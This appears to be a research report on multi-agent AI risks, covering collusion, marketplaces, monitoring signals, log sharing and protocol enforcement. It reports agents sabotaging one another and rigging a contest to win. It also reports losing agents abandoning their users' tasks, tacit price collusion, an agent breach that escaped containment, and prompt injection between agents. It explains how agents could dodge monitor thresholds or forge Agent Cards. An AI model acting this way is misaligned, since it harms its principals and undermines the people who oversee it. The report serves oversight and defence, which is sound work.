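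Other researchers have also seen agents exhaust a shared resource. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites work by Piatti and colleagues, who tested 15 models in three scenarios where agents drew on a common stock. The stock collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario. *Guardrails Between Agents* also describes Emergence World, a simulated town where agents work, vote and can commit crimes. When only the model was changed, outcomes ranged from stable government to total collapse. The company behind it ran each version of the town only once, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

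A marketplace would contain agents from several companies, running on different models with different instructions. That should make herding less severe, as Anthropic acknowledges. But many firms build their agents on the same few models, so a marketplace with hundreds of deployers may have much less variety than one would expect.

Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible goals, after noticing a case in real use. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at the start about the other two. With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another as deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other, disabling accounts and writing programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work.

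The outcomes varied by model. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, sometimes after one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and let the fastest version of the program win. The losers abandoned what their users had asked for, and in one run the agent that proposed the contest had picked a test it expected to win. In an open marketplace, a principal might not expect its agent to settle a dispute by conceding.

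A single agent has every ability these episodes required. They matter because a developer who tested one agent alone would have seen no conflict and no flood of requests.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents shared their discoveries and divided up the work, and they appear to have got further together than any would have alone. An independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and around 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging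 Face*). An alert on 27 June had already led staff to the agents' unauthorised message board, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

This is the most serious real case of agents gaining from one another's work, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, and nobody has published a comparison with a single agent that had the same time, computing power and notes. The earlier example of shared memory showed that a lone agent can sometimes match a group if it records its discoveries. Hundreds of agents were working at once, so the group's advantage may have been mostly speed. That would still matter a great deal to anyone trying to stop an attack, whether or not it counts as an emergent capability.

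### Prices and conventions without an agreement

Agents that act for different principals have reasons to compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether such agents compete. Their agents, based on GPT-4, set prices for rival sellers over hundreds of rounds. Each agent could see past prices and its own results, and could leave itself notes for the next round, but it could not message its rival. The instructions asked only for high long-run profit.

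The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level. The wording of their instructions had a large effect on those prices. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices fell, though not to the competitive level. In their written plans, the agents often expressed concern about starting a price war, and the researchers found evidence that this concern helped keep prices high. A shop could therefore give its agent an innocent-looking instruction and end up in something close to a cartel without contacting its competitors.

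Anthropic's more recent test had similar results. Three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same amount. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Keeping prices high together is better treated as a behaviour than as an emergent capability, even though one seller can't hold up the price of a whole market. The sellers don't combine skills or access, and each one only has to avoid cutting its price, which it could do anyway, though buyers still pay more as a result. Both experiments used simplified markets with a few sellers and one company's models, so they don't show how often real agents would collude, particularly if new sellers could enter.

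Groups can also develop preferences that their members do not have. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli demonstrated this in a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Agents met in random pairs, and each chose a name from a list. Both gained if the names matched and lost if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and did not know that it belonged to a larger population, yet the whole population usually came to use one name.

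The agents settled on some names far more often than others, even where a single agent with no history showed no preference among them. This bias arose from interactions between agents, so testing one agent alone would have missed it. A small group that always used a different name could also get the rest to adopt it once the group was large enough, and the size required varied widely between models. Choosing a name is a very simple task, and the agents were copies of a model in one laboratory, with no principals of their own. The result is still one of the clearest examples of emergent behaviour, because the researchers measured the individuals and the group separately. The agents gained no new capability, except in the weak sense that they could now coordinate on a name.

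### Buying and selling for other people

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which agents traded real belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without consulting the employees. They completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

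Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are sizeable. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

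The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Aggressive negotiating instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

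In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted to Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Their agents then traded the books. The participants had also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as their owners, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times and again found that the model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners' tastes.

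These studies show that agents can trade for people, and that a better agent can shift money from one side to the other unnoticed. They don't show a group capability beyond trade, which always takes two parties. The participants were colleagues with little money at stake, every agent was a Claude model, and Anthropic admitted them all. In terms of the three tiers, this was singular governance with different principals. An agent built by a stranger and designed to exploit the others would be a harder test.

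In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses such as restaurants, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for what they choose. The customers' agents strongly tended to take the first acceptable offer, although in principle they could have compared many and found the best one. As a result, replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. The customers' agents also got worse results when the search returned more options.

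Some businesses' agents tried to manipulate the customers' agents, for instance with false credentials or instructions hidden in messages. The manipulation could succeed, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues note in their survey of this work, but models differed greatly in how well they resisted it. The customers and businesses were synthetic, so the results are better evidence of weaknesses in the agents than of how much real customers would lose. A market that rewards speed over quality is again a behaviour, though a damaging one, because competing businesses would have a strong reason to speed up their agents instead of improving their products.

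### How much of Moltbook was human-made?

The best-known open setting is Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, which opened in January 2026. Most of its members were built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Within days, some agents appeared to have founded a religion or to be complaining about humans. Many observers saw this as a sign that a machine society was forming.

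Closer study made that doubtful. The security company Wiz found in February 2026 that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents registered on the site. The site also could not check whether an account belonged to an agent, so a person could post as one. The registration count was therefore a poor measure of how many independent agents were taking part.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate the agents' own activity from that of their owners. An OpenClaw agent left to itself wakes at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it disturbs the rhythm. Li traced six viral episodes and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human involvement, and the evidence for the others was mixed or insufficient. Li also found that four accounts had produced about a third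 of all comments. The human share may be larger than the method suggests, because an owner can write an agent's instructions in advance without disturbing the rhythm.

Agents that post without prompting may still not form a society. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) that Moltbook's agents changed little in response to one another. They kept their own writing habits and didn't converge on shared views or leaders. Moltbook gave them few reasons to agree, whereas agents in the laboratory experiment on names gained by matching one another.

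OpenClaw's public skill registry, ClawHub, more closely resembles an open marketplace, because strangers publish add-ons there that other people's agents use. In early 2026 the firm Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then listed and judged 341 of them malicious. It linked 335 of these to a single campaign. People had evidently planned the campaign, and it exploited an ordinary weakness, a directory that let almost anyone publish. The audit is good evidence that attackers will target places where agents look for tools, but not that agents formed a dangerous combination by themselves.

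Whether a harm is human-made or emergent affects who should act. If a person uploads a harmful skill, the registry's operator can remove it and investigators can look for the author. But when individually safe skills cause harm in combination, there may be no harmful item to remove and no one who intended the result. The automatic scan of skill pairs in the previous section suggests that such combinations exist, but nobody has shown that they have caused much trouble in use.

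### The missing experiment

The evidence for group capabilities comes mostly from groups with one owner. SwarmWorld's societies did better than isolated search in some respects, Mythos 5 groups could combine scattered facts, and OpenAI's agents made rapid progress by sharing discoveries. Where agents had different principals, researchers have mostly found behaviours such as price collusion, shared conventions and poor bargains that the losers don't notice. The settings that were really open to strangers contained much human activity presented as the work of agents.

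The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, and that recent incidents have borne out earlier warnings about this. That seems right for groups under one owner, although nobody has run the fair baseline on the most serious incident. Extending the argument to open marketplaces is a further step. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, makes the same distinction between the OpenAI swarm, which had a single owner, and the next case, in which agents of different people and organisations routinely deal with one another.

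OpenAI's agents could read one another's notes freely, whereas independently built agents have more to offer one another but share less of it. An informative experiment would take agents from several companies, give each one access that the others lack, let them find one another through protocols such as A2A, and compare what they achieve together with what each could do alone on the same budget.

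This experiment may be hard to find partly because no one is well placed to run it outside a laboratory. Anthropic could count its swarm's tokens, and DeepMind could read its agents' messages afterwards, because each company owned the whole group. Nobody has a complete record of what agents do in an open marketplace.

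## What would a monitor measure, and who is placed to see it?

A monitor has to watch groups of agents while they work, because nobody can test every group beforehand. A marketplace of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Running one-minute tests one after another would take almost a year for the pairs and about 316 years for the groups of three. Running many tests at once would help, but there are also about 41 billion groups of four, and each group would need testing on many tasks.

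The results also go out of date. When one agent changes, the 999 pairs and 498,501 groups of three that include it all need testing again. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a case in which a company updates the model inside its agent but the Agent Card still lists the same capabilities, so ordinary monitoring shows nothing new.

Even with unlimited computing power, a tester would not have access to most of the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that no company can put other companies' agents into its own test environment. It can build stand-ins, but the results depend on its guesses about how the real agents work. Advance testing is still worthwhile for the combinations most likely to cause harm, such as an agent that reads private files working with one that publishes documents. For other combinations, someone has to monitor live activity for signs of trouble.

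### Comparing groups with their members

The most direct signal is the gap between the hardest tasks groups complete and the hardest tasks single agents complete. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking what the most capable groups can do and how often new combinations of agents produce qualitatively new abilities.

Tomašev and colleagues give no formula, but a simple monitor might grade tasks by difficulty from 1 to 10 and record the highest grade at which the best groups succeed at least half the time. It would do the same for lone agents with the same resources. If groups reach grade 8 and lone agents reach grade 5, the gap is three grades. A gap that grew from one grade to three in a week would deserve investigation. General ability would require gaps in many fields, so each field would need its own score. Because general ability might also develop gradually, Tomašev and colleagues recommend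 watching the trend as well as any threshold.

They report no test of this signal, and it would be difficult to compute because ordinary commercial tasks aren't graded by difficulty and lone agents rarely attempt the same tasks with the same resources. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, note that no established framework measures even accuracy and reliability across a multi-agent workflow. A marketplace operator could post standard tasks at intervals and record what the resulting groups can do. To look for dangerous capabilities this way, it would need harmless tasks that require the same abilities.

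A comparison that takes fewer resources uses only tasks that a member has failed alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe this approach for people working with an AI model. People did better with the model's help even on questions it could not answer by itself, so they can't simply have been copying its answers. A monitor could look for groups that complete tasks each member has failed. It would have to rule out luck and extra attempts, and it would need records of failures, which companies have little reason to share.

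### Clusters in the interaction graph

An interaction graph uses points and links to record which agents call, pay or message which others. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a group acquiring general ability might appear in this graph as a stable, dense cluster, which they call an "intelligence core".

The density of a cluster is the number of links in use divided by the number possible. Six agents can form 15 pairs, so if 12 pairs exchange messages in a week, the density is 0.8. A marketplace of 1,000 agents with 5,000 links has an overall density of about 0.01, so the cluster stands out. To measure stability, the monitor checks how many of the 12 links recur in later weeks. It needs records of who contacted whom and when, but not the content of the messages.

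Many harmless groups would look the same. A freight broker, its customs agent and their regular translators form a dense, stable cluster simply because they do business together. But a dangerous combination may need only two agents and one message, so the graph is better for finding lasting organisations than brief encounters. Tomašev and colleagues would look for clusters whose members also accumulate resources and suddenly become better at solving problems, which should exclude most ordinary suppliers.

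Agents' identities are also hard to establish. Methods for finding clusters come largely from research on human social networks, but agents, unlike people, can be copied, deleted and restarted. One owner may also run many agents that appear independent. Most of the x402 payments described earlier passed between linked wallets, so a monitor that treated each wallet as a separate trader would mistake companies' payments to themselves for trade with others. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the methods need adapting, and they have not tested this signal either.

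### Sudden changes in behaviour

*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) tests a way to detect changes in agents without access to their inner workings. The monitor sends the same questions to every agent on two dates. It collects several answers to each question because a language model's answers vary. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.

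The monitor then averages the numbers for each question and calculates how far each agent's answers are from the other agents' and from its own earlier ones. From these distances it draws a map on which agents that answer alike lie close together. The distance an agent has moved between the two dates shows how much it has changed. To test whether chance could explain the movement, the monitor pools the agent's answers from both dates, splits them at random into two sets and measures the distance between the sets. It repeats this many times and checks how often the random distance is at least as large as the real one.

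Bridgeford and Helm tried the method in simulations and on 99 "digital congresspersons", copies of a small language model that each drew on the tweets of one member of the US Congress. The agents answered 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics and sweets), using the tweets available at each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. The largest changes in the health answers came in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The answers about sweets showed no such pattern, which suggests that the method detected a real change of opinion rather than just a drift in style.

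In the simulations, the test wrongly reported a change in 5% to 10% of the agents that had stayed the same. In a marketplace of 1,000 unchanged agents, that would produce 50 to 100 false reports per check. Asking each agent 100 questions 25 times each, as in the Congress experiment, would require 2.5 million answers per check. A faster test for whole groups kept false reports close to 5%. Both tests require permission to question the agents, and neither shows whether a change came from a new model, a new tool or new information.

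A more basic problem is that a group can gain an emergent capability without any member changing. When an agent that reads private files starts working with an agent that publishes documents, both may answer every question exactly as before. The method is better suited to catching a new model behind an unchanged Agent Card.

### Does the whole predict more than its parts?

One test of the group as a whole uses *mutual information*, a measure from information theory of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

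Let *V* be the state of the whole group now, *V′* its state one step later, and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ the current states of its *n* members. Writing *I* for mutual information, the score is

*S* = *I*(*V*; *V′*) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V′*) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ; *V′*)]

A positive score means that the state of the whole predicts the group's future better than the members' separate contributions can explain.

Suppose three agents each post a 0 or a 1 every minute. Each agent's posts look random, but the total is always odd one minute and even the next. Knowing whether the current total is odd or even gives one bit of information, because it perfectly predicts whether the next total will be odd or even. A single agent's post gives no information about this, so the score is 1 − 0, or 1. Now suppose all three agents post the same number, alternating together between 0 and 1. Each agent's post perfectly predicts the next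 state, so the score is 1 − 3, or −2, even though the agents are acting in unison. A monitor that relied on this score could miss herding among copies of one model.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of ten agents on a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so the agents needed to behave differently from one another. Riedl ran 600 groups on GPT-4.1. Some agents received only the rules, some also received an invented personality, and some were also told to think about what the others might do.

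Hundreds of groups played the same game, and their combined results were well above chance. Riedl found similar results with three other capable models. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed the main test individually at the usual 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce. A marketplace monitor often couldn't combine results this way, because it would have only a single group doing a particular job once.

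The score also doesn't measure ability. Groups succeeded about equally often under all three kinds of instruction. They did better when members contributed different information and also stayed aligned on the goal, but neither quality alone predicted success. Riedl did not compare the groups with a lone agent, which could presumably find a hidden number easily by halving the range after each guess. A positive score is therefore evidence of emergent behaviour, but at most a reason to test for an emergent capability.

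Riedl and Rosas explain that in groups of six or more, a full account of which members supply which information is too complex to compute. Analysts then have to use summary scores like this one, or study pairs and triples and risk missing what only a larger group can do. They also have to choose what counts as a member, which outcome to predict and how far ahead to predict it. The guessing game has an obvious outcome to predict, the distance from the target, but a marketplace where a thousand agents do unrelated jobs does not.

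### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose agents carry out 1,000,000 group tasks a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that detects 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At 15 minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts would take more than 30 people working full time.

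The assumed accuracy is optimistic. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the low end of what Bridgeford and Helm found for single agents, the same marketplace would produce about 50,000 false alerts a day. Most warnings from the automatic scan of skill pairs described earlier were false, even though the task was much easier because unsafe pairs were far more common.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it were also equally accurate, about eight true alerts and one false alert would remain. But signals computed from the same records tend to produce errors at the same time. A seasonal rush, for instance, may both create unusual clusters and change how agents behave. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alerts, 200 false alerts would remain.

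It would also be hard to know whether a monitor detects 90% of dangerous tasks. An operator can estimate false alarms from ordinary activity, but it needs known examples of danger to measure detection, and nobody has a collection of emergent capabilities from open marketplaces. Tomašev and colleagues recommend continuous staged attacks, including attacks by groups of adversarial agents. These would supply some examples, but mostly ones that resemble dangers somebody had already thought of.

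Alerts are also useless unless someone acts on them. OpenAI's staff had one weeks before they learned of the Hugging Face breach.

### Hidden and changing thresholds

If an operator investigates every agent that sends more than 100 messages a minute, an agent can avoid investigation by sending 99 or by splitting its messages between two identities. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, for example by spacing out their transactions to avoid an automatic halt. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target. They recommend keeping thresholds hidden and changing them, much as a company doesn't know exactly what will lead an auditor to look more closely. Reid and colleagues recommend the same for automatic limits on shared resources.

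Keeping thresholds secret makes it harder to hold the monitor to account. Suppose a marketplace operator suspends a freight broker's agent. The broker can't check whether its agent crossed a limit, whether competitors face the same limit, or whether the operator is favouring its own freight service. Developers who want to comply can't design their agents to follow a rule they haven't seen. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture central oversight and disable it or turn it against others. Such a capture would be harder to notice if the thresholds were secret.

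A reasonable compromise would be to publish what the monitor measures and how to appeal, but keep the exact trigger levels secret. The operator could show the levels to an independent auditor and publish them once they are no longer in use. Agents could still discover some of them by gradually increasing their activity until they triggered a response, so the operator would need to keep changing them.

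Thresholds that adapt to recent behaviour have a different weakness, which is that they can miss gradual changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared two kinds of monitor in small simulations. One judged agents against a fixed early period and kept raising alarms as the agents learned normally. The other judged them against the recent past, which allowed for learning but missed an agent that turned hostile slowly enough. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off. An operator could run both kinds, but would then have to deal with the false alarms from the first.

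### Who could see what in one purchase

Measuring any of these signals requires data that different companies hold. Suppose that in the dishwasher purchase, the café chain's agent sends the broker's agent a confidential contract with the chain's current supplier, because its delivery terms affect the freight quote. The broker's agent forwards the contract to a customs agent. Part of it is in Italian, so the customs agent sends it to a free translation tool, which posts its translations, including the supplier's prices, on a public website. Each agent did an ordinary job, and the leak required both access to the contract and a tool that publishes its translations.

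| Party | What it can see | What it misses | Signal it could compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text entering and leaving its model, including the contract | Steps that use another provider's model, or a model that the deployer runs itself | Changes in how its model behaves |
| Deployer (the café chain) | Its own agent's full log, the broker's Agent Card, the state of the task and the final quote | The customs agent, the translation tool and the leak | Changes in its own agent |
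| Tool host (the translation firm) | The document and the request to translate it | Who owns the document, and what the wider task is | Unusual calls to its own tool |
| Registry operator | Listings, and searches that use its directory | Whether anyone used what they found | Sudden growth in listings or searches |
| Marketplace operator, if there is one | Matches, messages and payments that pass through its service | Anything the agents do elsewhere | Clusters, and some comparisons of groups with single agents |
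| Payment network | Payer, payee, amount and time | The content of the work, and any free service | Clusters of agents that pay one another |
| Public authority | Public data, complaints, and records that companies hand over | Most activity while it is happening | Patterns across companies, usually afterwards |

The model provider may be able to see the most. If all three agents run on one company's model, that company processes the contract three times and could in principle connect the conversations. But it would have to inspect its customers' confidential text to do so, and it may not be able to tell from its records that the three customers are working on the same task.

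Model providers and deployers are also the most likely to have access to an agent's written reasoning, which can be the best evidence of collusion. Reid and colleagues recommend reviewing it but warn against training agents to avoid suspicious reasoning, because that would encourage them to collude in ways that are harder to detect.

A marketplace operator can notice patterns in events that look trivial to each participant. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts, including 60 duplicates from one source. An agent's owner might notice one strange post or one unexpected action, but the platform could count all 60. In an open environment, there is no platform between the participants, so there may be no one well placed to map their interactions.

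Payment networks can operate across marketplaces, and some now distinguish agents from people. When a customer uses Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can tell that an agent made the purchase. A card payment still wouldn't reveal which other agents contributed to the decision. In the example, the translation was free, so the step that caused the leak left no payment record.

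Outsiders can sometimes find a pattern without access to private records. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Researchers could study this because petrol prices are public. The supplier may well be the first to notice the leaked contract, when it comes across its own prices online.

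### Joining the records

An investigator would need records from at least four companies to reconstruct the leak. A *shared trace identifier* would let the investigator join them. The café chain's software creates a random number when the task begins and attaches it to every request. Each agent passes this number on, gives its own step a second number, and records the number of the step that called it. The investigator can then collect every entry for the task and put the steps in order, from the café chain to the broker, the customs agent and the translation tool. Software companies already follow requests through their own systems this way.

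Between companies, the trace breaks whenever an agent fails to forward the trace identifier. If each agent forwards it 90% of the time, the identifier survives three handoffs 73% of the time and ten handoffs only 35% of the time. An agent can also evade tracing by dropping the identifier or starting a new one. The trace may also lead to an agent whose owner nobody can identify.

An identifier also doesn't ensure that the records are true. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company cryptographically sign its own records. A signature commits the company to what it recorded, though it can't prove that the action happened. A tamper-evident log would reveal any later changes to the records.

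*Taint tracing* follows the data instead of the task. The café chain's software labels the contract as confidential, and every copy keeps the label. An investigator can use the labels to find where a problem started. If the customs agent's software also checked the labels, it could refuse to send the contract to a public tool and prevent the leak. The label may disappear when an agent paraphrases the contract, unless the surrounding software carries it over.

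People also have to be able to read the records. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that interact repeatedly may drift from ordinary language into a shorthand that people can't interpret without special tools. A company can require its agent to add a plain explanation to each message, but the explanation may not match the agent's reasoning.

Tracing helps after the event. To monitor a task as it happens, companies would have to pool their logs or share them very quickly, and they have good reasons to refuse. The logs of this purchase contain the supplier's contract, the broker's rates and perhaps employees' names and messages. A shared store of logs would attract thieves and could help sellers' agents match one another's prices.

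Shared data can also travel further than anyone planned. In O'Reilly's example, a team hoping to personalise its service adds information about users' feelings to the data its agents exchange. The information then reaches every outside agent further along the chain.

Companies could share only metadata, such as the trace identifier, the time, the parties and the type of action. This would be enough to draw the interaction graph and show that the café chain's task reached a public translation tool, but not that the tool received a confidential contract. Even without content, a list of who trades with whom may be a trade secret.

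Other methods hide particular details. A company can replace a customer's name with a placeholder and keep the real name in separate software that gives it only to authorised recipients. It can also use cryptography to prove a fact, such as that an account holds enough money for a purchase, without revealing the data behind it. Reid and colleagues suggest both methods for dealings between agents, and both could be adapted to logs. But someone has to decide in advance which details and facts a monitor will need, which is difficult when the aim is to find capabilities that nobody expected.

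An independent body could hold the full logs and restrict access to approved investigators and monitoring software. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar restrictions for shared databases of incidents and vulnerabilities. Pooling the logs this way would probably allow the best detection, but it would also put many companies' secrets in one place and give whoever controlled the body a great deal of power.

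Alternatively, each company could keep its own logs and disclose the relevant parts only after an incident. This protects secrets much better, but it can't stop the harm that prompts the investigation. For live monitoring, companies could calculate totals themselves and share only those, though Reid and colleagues describe such methods as being at an early stage. Totals protect privacy by hiding individual records, but that also hides rare dangers, since ten dangerous tasks among a million would barely change a total.

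## What can the protocols enforce?

MCP and A2A can make two parties identify themselves to each other and check permissions before they exchange anything. Neither protocol requires anyone to check what several agents can do together. In the example of the leaked supplier contract, every agent could have fully complied with both protocols.

### What is mandatory, optional and absent

Protocol specifications use "must", "should" and "may" to show how binding each rule is. Software that breaks a "must" doesn't conform to the standard, developers need a good reason to ignore a "should", and a "may" is optional. No inspector enforces these rules, so in practice a rule has force when the other side can check it and refuse to continue. For example, a client can reject an Agent Card with an invalid signature, but it can't check whether the agent behind the card keeps proper logs.

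The table compares the current versions, the revision that Model Context Protocol (2026) published on 28 July and version 1.0 of A2A.

| Feature | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each side should name its software, but need not prove who owns it | Agents must authenticate requests by whatever method they declare; signing a card is optional |
| Permissions | Optional, with strict rules for those who use them | Mandatory check on every request, but each agent sets its own limits |
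| Human input | A server can ask for it | An agent can pause for approval, but no rule fixes when it must |
| Tracing | Optional convention | Optional extension |
| Registry vetting | Left to each registry | Left to each registry |
| Checks on combinations of agents or permissions | Absent | Absent |

Earlier versions of MCP made authorisation optional and only recommended that a person be able to refuse a tool call. The July changelog lists no change to either rule.

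Even the mandatory parts often fail in practice. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish an Agent Card, but software that follows the specification could read the cards of only ten.

### What a signed card proves

Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. The café chain's agent would then send its contract to a stranger. A forger could also remove a login requirement or add skills the real agent lacks, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents.

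A signature protects against such changes. The broker's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, and computes a signature from that text and a private key. The purchasing agent's software downloads the card, sets the signature aside, rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the broker's public key. If anyone has altered the card's contents, the check fails.

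Under A2A, agents may sign their cards, and clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Developers who use AG2 have to switch on both steps themselves. A signature can include the address where the client will find the public key, so an attacker who replaces the whole card can supply a matching key. A client can avoid this by keeping its own list of trusted keys, but it won't have a key for a broker it has never dealt with. Anyone can also forge the signature on a card signed with an example key from a published standard, because the private half of that key is public. Lumar's *A2A agent card* documents an automatic website check that includes a test for such cards.

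Ghumare explains that a signature protects the card's contents, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This is more accurate than the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, which presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. The card's field for the provider's name is optional. Even a perfect identity check would cover only one link, so the café chain would know that it had reached the real broker but not whom the broker would hire.

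### Two permissions that pass every check

An agent often proves its permissions to a server with a *token*, a digital pass. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that since mid-2025, MCP has required each token to be valid for only one server. A token for the café chain's contract store, for example, won't work at a payment service. The July revision also forbids clients from reusing login credentials with an authority that did not issue them. These rules make it harder for a malicious server to collect a token and use it elsewhere.

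Suppose one permission lets the café chain's agent read supplier contracts, and another lets the customs agent submit documents to the translation tool. The first is harmless if the café chain's agent can't publish anything, and the second is harmless if the customs agent has only public documents. When the purchase begins, the contract store accepts the first token as valid and releases the contract. The agents then pass the contract along in ordinary messages, which the token doesn't control. The translation tool accepts the second token as valid and publishes the translation. Both servers applied their rules correctly, but those rules didn't require either server to check the other permission.

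Preventing this leak would take a rule covering both permissions, such as "nothing from the contract store may reach a tool that publishes". Whoever enforced it would have to know both permissions and track the document from one agent to the other. If a single agent held both permissions, its own software could do this. Model Context Protocol lets servers annotate their tools to show, for example, whether a tool only reads data or reaches outside its local environment. An agent's software could use these annotations to decide when to ask for approval before combining a private source with an outside tool. But annotations are only hints written by the tool's owner, and here each agent uses just one of the two tools, so neither agent's software has both sets of hints.

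Narrower permissions would help. If the café chain's agent had been able to read only the contract's delivery terms, it couldn't have leaked the prices. But agents still can't easily pass on narrower permissions. Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) says that MCP's authorisation assumes a person approving access in a browser. A standard way for agents to prove their own identity and delegate limited authority to sub-agents is still only planned.

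The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has published drafts on the same problem. According to one draft, no existing standard lets a server confirm that an agent started by another agent is legitimate or that its permissions haven't grown. The draft proposes that a certificate authority sign a template for each kind of agent, and that every new agent carry a verifiable record of its origin. This would expose an impostor or an agent with inflated permissions, but the contract leak involved neither.

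### Asking a person

An A2A agent can pause a task and ask for authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs approval to restart a live payments service. If the client that receives the request is also an agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request to its own client. A request from the customs agent could therefore travel back through the broker to a manager at the café chain.

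This could stop a harmful step if the customs agent recognised the risk and asked for approval. But A2A doesn't specify which actions need approval, and the client may answer the request itself or refer it to another agent, so a person may never see it. A manager who does receive the request might read only "Approve translation of a customs document?" and reasonably agree. The request covers one agent's action, but the danger comes from where the document came from and where it will go.

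In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server that needs more information can return a result marked "input required", and the client retries the request with the answer. A draft extension for file transfers, which the MCP project described in November 2026, requires the agent's software to obtain the user's approval before sending a file. If no user is present, the software follows the agent's own policy instead. That exception could cover much of the trade in a marketplace where agents work without supervision.

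### Traces and registries

MCP's July revision documents a standard place in each request for an optional trace identifier, and A2A offers tracing as an optional extension. An A2A agent that doesn't support an extension should normally ignore it and continue, so a trace could end at the customs agent without anyone noticing. Ghumare adds that developers instrument the A2A and MCP parts of a task separately, which makes it hard to follow a request from one into the other. A complete trace would have helped an investigator find the leak but wouldn't have prevented it.

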